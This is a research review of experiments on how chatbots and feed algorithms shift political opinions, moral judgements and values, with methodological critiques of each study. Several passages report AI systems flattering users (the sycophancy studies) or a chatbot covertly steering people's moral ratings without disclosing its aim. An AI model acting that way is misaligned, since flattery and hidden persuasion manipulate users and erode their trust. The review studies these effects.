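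This is more reassuring about everyday decisions than about politics. Only a few of the tasks involved public policy, such as rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Participants had first seen most of the problems only minutes earlier, so an opposing argument could easily be new to them. But most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot that briefly mentions the other side's arguments may add little.

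As their choices converged, the chatbot's users also became more confident in their decisions, by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks that depended on personal preference. If the same happened in politics, people might agree more with one another but be harder to persuade afterwards.

Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that challenged them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to a point, and current products may already have reached it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

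Two other studies are less informative about political extremity. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which one conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right. But the conversations were about personal conflicts, and the comparison was with a chatbot that resisted agreeing, so the experiments don't measure the effect of AI compared with no AI. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. With only 83 participants in total, the difference between the disagreeing and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance.

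### Why the results differ

The choice of sources probably explains part of the difference between the history experiment and the voter guides. GPT-4o had to select what was important about the Seattle strike, whereas BallotBot worked from a document that gave both campaigns space. Most voters don't use anything like BallotBot. Yamil Velez, a political scientist who worked on Sevi's chatbot, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally rely on a verified database, but that existing ones pull data from across the internet. The voter-guide trials are therefore better evidence of what a carefully built tool can do than of what the general-purpose chatbots people already use do.

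How familiar people are with a topic also seems to affect how much their opinions shift, but it doesn't reliably predict the shift. Xu and colleagues found that summaries about benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the issue, but they found no such pattern for summaries about harms. The young voters in Sevi's experiments evidently knew little about the parties at first. They learned a lot but hardly changed their party preferences, which depend on much more than knowing a party's position on rent.

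The studies also differed greatly in how closely their outcomes were related to what people had read. Shu and colleagues asked about strikes immediately after people had read about a strike. Ash and colleagues asked about votes nearly four weeks after people first used the chatbot, by which time they had seen the rest of the campaign. A small effect would be much easier to find in the first case, so the different results don't necessarily mean that one chatbot was more influential.

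A trial in Benin should better show what happens when people use a chatbot freely for several weeks. Eke and colleagues (2026) planned to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of 12 April 2026, according to their registration, *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*. A third would get no chatbot, a third would get a general-purpose one through WhatsApp, and a third would get both that chatbot and a fact-checking one. Quizzes with rewards would encourage students to use the tools from 2 April to 15 May, but students could ask what they liked, as often as they liked. The researchers would measure policy positions, turnout and choice of candidate, as well as knowledge.

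The trial is due to run until June 2027, and its registration lists no results. Its findings may differ from those of the UK trial, which compared chatbots with a search engine. Only 32% of people in Benin have internet access and mobile data is expensive, so some of the students may use the chatbot to look up things they would otherwise not have looked up at all.

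## Do chatbots change values, or only opinions on issues?

Chatbots can change people's moral judgements, and one experiment found that an ordinary conversation briefly changed which values people put first. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can change a person's priorities permanently. The longest-lasting effects so far are on answers to moral questions, which researchers asked again two weeks later.

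### How researchers measure a person's values

The best-known model of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The original version has ten basic values, such as power, security and benevolence, which a later version splits into nineteen. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle and divides it into four groups. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, so people who rate one highly tend to rate the next one highly, while values on opposite sides conflict.

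| Group | What it covers | Opposite group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to you, and for everyone else | Self-enhancement | Social |

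Schwartz (2022) says that people everywhere feel the conflict between opposite groups of values. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that the average ranking of values is surprisingly similar in most societies.

The full questionnaire describes 57 people, three for each of the nineteen values. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Researchers also ask about values in long-running surveys such as the World Values Survey, but they do so to compare countries and years rather than to test someone before and after a conversation.

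Researchers mostly want to know how each person ranks the values, but some people give high ratings to everything. GESIS, a German social science institute, therefore recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their score for each value. If one person rates power 4 and benevolence 5 and averages 4.5 over the whole questionnaire, and another rates them 2 and 3 and averages 2.5, both end up with −0.5 for power and 0.5 for benevolence, so they have the same priorities.

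This subtraction can mislead because the adjusted scores add up to roughly zero, so a rise in one value automatically lowers the others. Someone who starts to rate success more highly will seem to care less about other people, even if their answers about other people haven't changed. Borg and Bardi also show that a person's average rating can be meaningful in itself, which is another reason to check the raw answers.

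### Why values should be harder to move

One good argument can change someone's opinion of a tax, because that opinion may rest on only two or three considerations, while a value rests on much more. Research cited by Rahman and colleagues suggests that a person's overall ranking of values usually changes gradually over years. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) add in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* that people often strongly resist attempts to change their moral principles.

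Values can change, though. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that found small to medium effects on the priorities people reported. One 30-minute exercise, designed to make people value caring for others more, had an effect that was still detectable four weeks later. But these exercises were designed to change particular values, and most chatbot conversations aren't.

An appeal to values can also change an opinion without changing the values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot. One version argued for cuts and another for increases, both by appealing to fiscal conservatism without naming it, and a third stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points with the version arguing for cuts, rose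 by 0.18 with the one arguing for increases and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Views on spending in five other areas, including schools and the environment, didn't differ detectably between the groups. If the appeals had made people more fiscally conservative in general, those views should have changed too.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people whose politics clashed with the chatbot's message moved further from that message. The evidence for this is weak. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 wanted more defence spending than before, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to a neutral chatbot.

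A chatbot could have three effects that are easy to confuse. It could change someone's answer to a single question, such as whether a judge may preside over a friend's trial. It could make someone more aware of some of their values for an hour, so that many of their answers shift together and then shift back. Or it could change what they put first in life, which should show up in unrelated decisions months later. Only the last is a change of values in Schwartz's sense.

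### A brief shift towards personal interests

*Deflecting the Value Compass* is the most direct test. Rahman and colleagues took 200 US adults through three rounds in a session of about half an hour. In each round, participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a third of the values questionnaire. In all three requests, the poster's own interests conflicted with other people's. One poster had been offered a better job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. Another was an 18-year-old who wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away but provided most of the care for a younger sibling.

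Nobody used AI in the first round. In the second, 150 people discussed the request with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner", helping the person reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 people, the control group, used the same screen to read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the request. In the third round, everyone worked without AI again.

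The main outcome was personal focus, which compares the two personal groups of values with the two social ones:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

Here $OC$, $SE$, $CO$ and $ST$ are a person's average ratings for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and each weight is the number of questions about that value. A score of zero means the person gives personal and social values equal importance. The person's overall average cancels out, so a tendency to rate everything highly doesn't affect the score.

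All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the second round, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more among ChatGPT users than in the control group, 0.38 more among Claude users and 0.31 more among Gemini users. These are standardised effects of 0.37 to 0.51. A person's score would rise by 0.43 if they rated three of the seven personal questions one step higher and changed nothing else.

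Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. The adjusted scores for self-transcendence fell, but the raw answers changed little, so participants didn't report caring much less about others.

By the end of the third round, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About two-thirds of the gap closed because the chatbot users moved back. The rest closed because the control group continued to drift slightly towards personal focus. The chatbot users therefore hadn't fully returned to where they started.

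A small lasting effect is still possible. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could usually detect a difference between groups only if it was at least about 0.37 points, roughly the size of the original shift. In the political persuasion experiments, about a third of the effect remained after a month. If a third of this shift had lasted, the researchers would probably have missed it.

Even a brief shift in values could matter if it comes while someone is making a decision. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that the values people have in mind while deciding best predict what they choose. Someone who consults a chatbot before every big decision might choose differently each time without changing their general priorities.

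It isn't clear what caused the shift. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so some of the effect may come from having more time to think. The researchers note that all three models moved people in the same direction, and link this to earlier tests in which commercial models expressed values typical of rich Western countries. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. Talking through their dilemma with anyone may simply draw people's attention to what they want.

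### Moral advice can work without any reasons

Other experiments measured moral judgements rather than priorities. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 people read advice from ChatGPT and then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Among those whose advice favoured sacrificing one person to save five, 70% said that pushing was right, compared with 27% of those who read the opposite advice.

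The researchers gave other participants the same recommendations without ChatGPT's reasons. For them, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the reasons made no detectable difference. Political chatbots, by contrast, usually had to give facts to persuade people. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people in a painful dilemma welcome any way out. If so, the advice decided this case for them but probably didn't change their principles. ChatGPT gave the advice in December 2022 and had stopped taking sides on this dilemma by the time the researchers wrote up the results.

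Flattery can also affect how people judge a particular case. In one of the experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. They may have cared just as much about treating people well but thought the other person was at fault this time.

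Ordinary advice may also make people's moral choices more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their chatbot narrowed the differences between people in moral tasks about as much as in other tasks.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the participant's rating without revealing that aim. For the other four, the controls, it chatted about something unrelated, such as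 cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

The chatbot's direction depended on the first rating. If this was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter judgement, and if it was above 5, for a more lenient one. At exactly 5, it chose at random. These are the average ratings for the 26 people who had scenarios of every type:

| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
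|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Regression to the mean would probably have moved people's ratings in the same directions without the chatbot, so the lasting shifts both up and down may not be its effect. People's answers vary from day to day, and an unusually low rating is often partly an accident. Someone who usually answers 5 may happen to say 3 and go back to 5 next time. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway.

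If the spread of ratings stays the same, the expected later rating is

$$\text{later rating} = m + r\,(\text{first rating} - m),$$

where $m$ is the average rating and $r$ is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. The average first rating in the study was about 6. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the correlation over two weeks was 0.65. Scenarios that started at 7.49 would then fall to 6.97 with no chatbot at all, which is exactly what happened. Those that started at 3.19 would rise to 4.17, about two-thirds of the observed increase.

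The flat control line doesn't rule out regression to the mean. The first ratings in the control scenarios included both high and low ones and averaged near the middle, so movements up and down would largely cancel out. Regression could also explain why the shifts looked slightly bigger after two weeks. People tend to repeat a rating they remember giving five minutes ago, but two weeks later they have probably forgotten it.

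Teng and colleagues reply with a supplementary analysis that splits the control scenarios into those initially rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Ratings in both groups showed no detectable change immediately after the unrelated chat, while ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about did change. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, although the evidence for the lenient direction is only just significant ($p = 0.045$).

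This answer is much weaker for the lasting effect. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings also fell for the control scenarios first rated above 5 ($p = 0.005$), which the researchers attribute to regression. Ratings held steady over the same period for the scenarios that the chatbot had argued about, and the researchers take this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the control ratings were moving closer to the others. The supplementary analysis doesn't compare the whole change from the first rating to the follow-up for scenarios that started at the same level, which is the comparison that matters here.

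Even if the shifts were real and lasting, they probably weren't changes in moral values. A change in someone's values should push related judgements in a consistent direction, but the same person often became stricter about one scenario and more lenient about another, depending on their first rating of each. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

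### Chatbots with fixed moral principles

Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem of regression by choosing the chatbot's direction at random. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One followed rules that made some acts wrong whatever their results, and the other favoured whatever produced the most well-being overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

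In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other half, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both principles reject it. Comparing a person's answers to the two halves gives separate scores for rule-based and outcome-based thinking.

The two groups had similar scores at the start. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and people who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain these gaps, because it would affect both groups equally.

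This is the best evidence that a chatbot can have a lasting effect on moral judgement. However, participants had discussed each of the 20 dilemmas with the chatbot, in about 50 exchanges altogether, and then answered the same 20 again. They may have adopted a principle or just remembered what they decided about each case. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

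The second experiment looked for effects beyond the dilemmas. 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot or, in a control group, judged them alone. They then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't mentioned, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The rule-based chatbot increased rule-based thinking, and people who scored higher on rule-based thinking were less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that, by increasing rule-based thinking, the chatbot lowered support for most of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot.

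If a conversation about imaginary dilemmas can change views on abortion and vaccination, it has affected something broader than a single opinion. But random assignment supports only the estimate of the chatbot's effect on rule-based thinking. The link between rule-based thinking and views on the policies is a correlation, which may have another cause. Rule-based answers to the dilemmas mostly mean rejecting a proposed act, and every policy was a proposal for something new. Someone used to saying no might reject both gun restrictions and torture without having changed any moral principle. Participants also rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so it is unknown whether any change in their views lasted.

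## Do recommender systems change their users' politics?

Recommender systems can change their users' political opinions. In a 2023 experiment on X, researchers moved some users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic feed, and within seven weeks those users had become somewhat more conservative on several issues. But users who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't become less conservative, and earlier experiments that switched off or altered the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes. A likely reason is that people keep following the accounts an algorithm introduced them to, although the evidence for this is incomplete.

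### How a feed can influence opinion

Chatbots mostly influence people who ask them something, but a feed can influence someone who only opened an app to look at a friend's photos. Early social media feeds showed the newest posts from the accounts a user followed. Platforms now mostly choose posts they predict will get views, clicks, comments or watch time (Stray, Baker and colleagues, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). They put the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top, and some add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

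A recommender system changes which arguments and events a user sees each day. It can also lead the user to follow new accounts, whose posts will keep appearing even if the user later returns to a chronological feed. Every click also informs later predictions, so a passing interest in politics may fill the feed with political posts.

Nobody has to intend a political effect. If activists' posts get more replies than news reports do, an algorithm that looks for replies will favour activists. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found roughly this pattern when several hundred X users saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting:

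| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm cut news by more than half, but its tilt towards conservative posts was fairly small. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one, presumably because the study had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

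### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run three experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Each experiment changed people's feeds for three months. They published the results in July 2023.

| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content on both, less uncivil content on Facebook |
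| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share of posts down from 53.7% to 36.2% |

The first experiment, which gave people chronological feeds, is the closest to switching the algorithm off. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these people spent substantially less time on both platforms but showed no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Removing reshared posts didn't detectably change political attitudes either, but it did leave people knowing less about the news, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

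The third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. The researchers lowered the feed ranking of every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Sources from the other side filled less than half of the freed space, and users became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a threshold slightly below the apparent effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries.

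Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution, but probably not for dismissing the results. The company couldn't block publication, and the academics had the final say on the analysis. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

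### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation because in 2023 every user could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they normally used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to keep using it until a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 85% said they had used the assigned feed all or most of the time.

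This amounted to two experiments, one with the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed and one with the 3,759 who began with the algorithmic feed. In each, about half switched to the other feed and the rest kept the one they had.

| At the end of the study | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
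| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and worsened views of Zelensky by 7.4 points. The 95% intervals have lower bounds of about 1 or 2 points and upper bounds between 9 and 13, so the true effects could be very small or nearly twice as large. An index of all the questions about policies and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations.

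Most of the movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing, although the study was too small to be sure. People changed their views on issues in the news, but their partisanship and their dislike of the other side (affective polarisation) didn't change detectably in either experiment.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A small sample can't explain this, because that comparison included three times as many people. If switching it off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on, the index would have moved 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. The estimate was 0.02 in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04 based on the reported p-value.

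### Why switching it off might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the main reason is whom people follow. Nearly half of the participants let them check which accounts they followed. Among those who began with the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. The increase was clearest for accounts run by conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on whom people followed.

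The researchers also found that, after the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had kept the chronological feed. People who had switched the algorithm on would therefore still have seen much of the new material if they had gone back to the chronological feed.

The results table contains another hint that the algorithm had already shifted its regular users' views before the study began. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. On Zelensky, for example, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so the match could be a coincidence.

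This explanation has gaps. No group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect lasts rather than observing it. New follows may also explain only part of the effect. About 4 in 100 people started following a conservative account because of the algorithm, a smaller share than the net shift in opinion on Zelensky. Others may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed. Some people may have changed their minds because of posts the algorithm showed them directly, and kept the new opinion.

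The two groups of users may also differ in how easily a feed influences them. People with the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they didn't measure traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both someone's choice of feed and their reaction to a new one.

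The participants in the Meta experiments already used Facebook and Instagram, so if the explanation is right, the algorithms may have shaped whom they followed and what they thought long before the researchers switched them off. Three months of chronological posts might not undo that. Guess and colleagues' result is good evidence that switching off the algorithm for one election campaign wouldn't have changed attitudes much, but not that the algorithm never had any effect.

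The X experiment doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had an effect either, because the Meta researchers never tested switching it on for people who weren't used to it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure the effects of years of earlier use. But they found no sign that their results differed by how long people had been on Facebook, which is slight evidence against the idea that long exposure hides an effect.

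Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation better. People who leave lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result fell short of the threshold the researchers set in advance. Leaving also frees up time for television, friends and other apps, so these experiments can't isolate the role of followed accounts.

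### Pushing hostile posts down the feed

Researchers can change what an algorithm promotes instead of switching it off. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that did this on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party's supporters or support for political violence. A political post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of these kinds.

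The experiment lasted ten days, and participants' X feeds changed only in the last seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test of seeing fewer hostile posts and 529 in a test of seeing more, each with its own control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

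Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. But a shift of 2 degrees is small, and both intervals come close to zero. The last survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. By then, the effects on anger and sadness that appeared while people were scrolling were no longer detectable.

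Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last for months. Their browser extension changed the feeds of people using Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer, from before the 2024 US election until early 2025. The study had 9,386 participants and tested five alternative algorithms. One favoured posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from a range of reliable outlets.

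On average, the five new algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The reduction in polarisation is very small for six months of altered feeds, although the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

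### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Critics have worried that YouTube leads viewers from ordinary political videos to extreme ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

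In the first three experiments, participants watched one video and then chose up to four more from recommendations. For some people, two of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the other side. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy opinions. The researchers could reliably detect shifts of 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale of policy opinion, and in most comparisons they found no shift. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 3 points further to the right and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video 5 points to the right.

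The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. People watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and there was no detectable difference in opinion between the two groups. The videos could persuade people, because moderates did respond to whether they were liberal or conservative. The recommendations that the researchers collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme from one video to the next.

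These results count against the idea that a slightly more slanted algorithm quickly radicalises large numbers of viewers. But the two sets of recommendations led people to choose only slightly different videos. Slanted recommendations changed the political mix of the videos chosen by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Each person chose four videos, so 12 points is about half a video. As Liu and colleagues point out, the study also can't show the effect of watching every evening for years.

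### Why the experiments disagree

Political content made up 6.9% of what the median US Facebook user saw in 2020, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. The two studies defined politics differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. X's algorithm increased the share of political posts, whereas Facebook's must have reduced it, since people saw more political content once the researchers switched the algorithm off.

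This could explain why changing Facebook's feed had less effect than switching on X's algorithm. But both halves of the X experiment used the same platform, weeks and questions, so this can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect.

Timing has the same problem as an explanation. The Meta experiments took place during a bitter presidential campaign, when Nyhan and colleagues think opinions may be especially hard to change, while Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in a summer without a national election. But Piccardi and colleagues found effects in the middle of the 2024 campaign.

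Results from an experiment on one version of a feed may not apply to later versions, because platforms keep changing their algorithms. Facebook made political and civic news less visible in January 2021, weeks after the Meta experiments ended, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). The effect of a chronological feed may also vary from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to such a feed and found that engagement rose in about a third of the months.

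The size of the change to people's feeds explains the difference in results better than its duration does. The Meta experiments lasted longer than the X experiments that found effects, but they removed less of the content most likely to cause hostility. Participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, most of them unrelated to politics, but only about one fewer uncivil post. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 11% of them hostile, and the extension removed roughly nine-tenths of the hostile ones, or about 15 a day. The two studies defined uncivil and hostile posts differently, but the gap is large enough that their different results are unsurprising.

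The choice of outcome also matters. The opinions that moved in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were about current events, where people may be less settled than they are about their party. Nyhan and colleagues mostly measured whether people's answers matched their own side's positions. They also compared liberals with conservatives and did not find that the two groups' scores were affected differently. Their result therefore isn't explained by a feed pushing everyone to the right, which would raise conservatives' scores and lower liberals', and might leave the average unchanged.

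Of these explanations, only earlier exposure can account for the difference between switching X's algorithm on and switching it off, unless the two groups of users differed in some way the researchers didn't measure. Experienced users can still change, however. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study were already using X's algorithmic feed, and their feelings moved in both directions. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension pushed those down as well. This may be why the extension affected regular users and a chronological feed didn't.

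A better test would follow new users from the day they join, or switch the algorithm on for some people and later switch it off. Nyhan and colleagues also call for longer experiments and experiments on new users.

### What changing one person's feed leaves out

Even the largest of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users, so politicians, newspapers and influencers had no reason to change what they posted. A change to everybody's feed would give them one. A newspaper whose posts appear less than half as often as before might start writing more like the activists who are replacing it in the feed, and its print readers would see the new style too.

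An experiment that compares two groups of users can't detect this kind of spillover, because both groups read the same newspapers. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that what spreads on X can reach people who have never opened the app, because journalists and politicians use X heavily and can bring its content into the news and parliamentary debates.

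Other users' feeds also affect what a participant sees. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds in the Meta study still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Liu and colleagues held the supply of videos largely fixed, although in reality creators make more of whatever gets recommended.

Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would have a reason to make less divisive posts. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Creators might instead learn to write hostile posts that the algorithms fail to recognise, which could make the effect smaller than in the experiment.

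## How large a national shift would the experimental effects add up to?

Under moderate assumptions, one political conversation with AI per person would move a country's average opinion by a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale. Regular conversations could move it by a point or more if their effects add up, but nobody has shown that they do. If different AI systems push in opposite directions, the average might not move at all, however persuasive each system is.

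### A simple model

A rough estimate multiplies four quantities and adds a fifth:

$$\text{average shift} = \text{exposure} \times \text{net slant} \times \text{effect} \times \text{persistence} + \text{spillover}$$

- Exposure is the share of the population that meets political output from AI.
- Net slant is the share of exposures that lean one way minus the share that lean the other way. It is 1 if they all lean the same way and 0 if the two sides balance.
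- Effect is how many points one exposure moves a person in the direction it leans, compared with whatever the person would have read or heard instead.
- Persistence is the share of that movement that remains when opinion is measured.
- Spillover is the average shift caused by other people's exposure, for example through news articles that journalists wrote with AI.

Purely as an illustration, suppose 30% of a country has one exposure each. Three quarters of the exposures lean one way and one quarter the other, so the net slant is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Each exposure moves people 3 points, a third of the movement lasts, and there is no spillover. The average shift is then

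$$0.30 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.15 \text{ points}.$$

Three points is a cautious figure for the effect. Chatbots that were trying to persuade people moved them about 9 points, while GPT-4o's default history summaries differed from Wikipedia's by the equivalent of 2.5. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
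| None | 0.15 |
| Exposures split evenly between the two sides | 0 |
| All exposures lean the same way | 0.30 |
| 8% exposed (US adults who used chatbots for 2026 election information) | 0.04 |
| 60% exposed (US adults who read AI search summaries) | 0.30 |
| Effect of 9 points | 0.45 |
| 14% of the effect persists | 0.06 |
| Ten exposures each, which add up fully | 1.5 |

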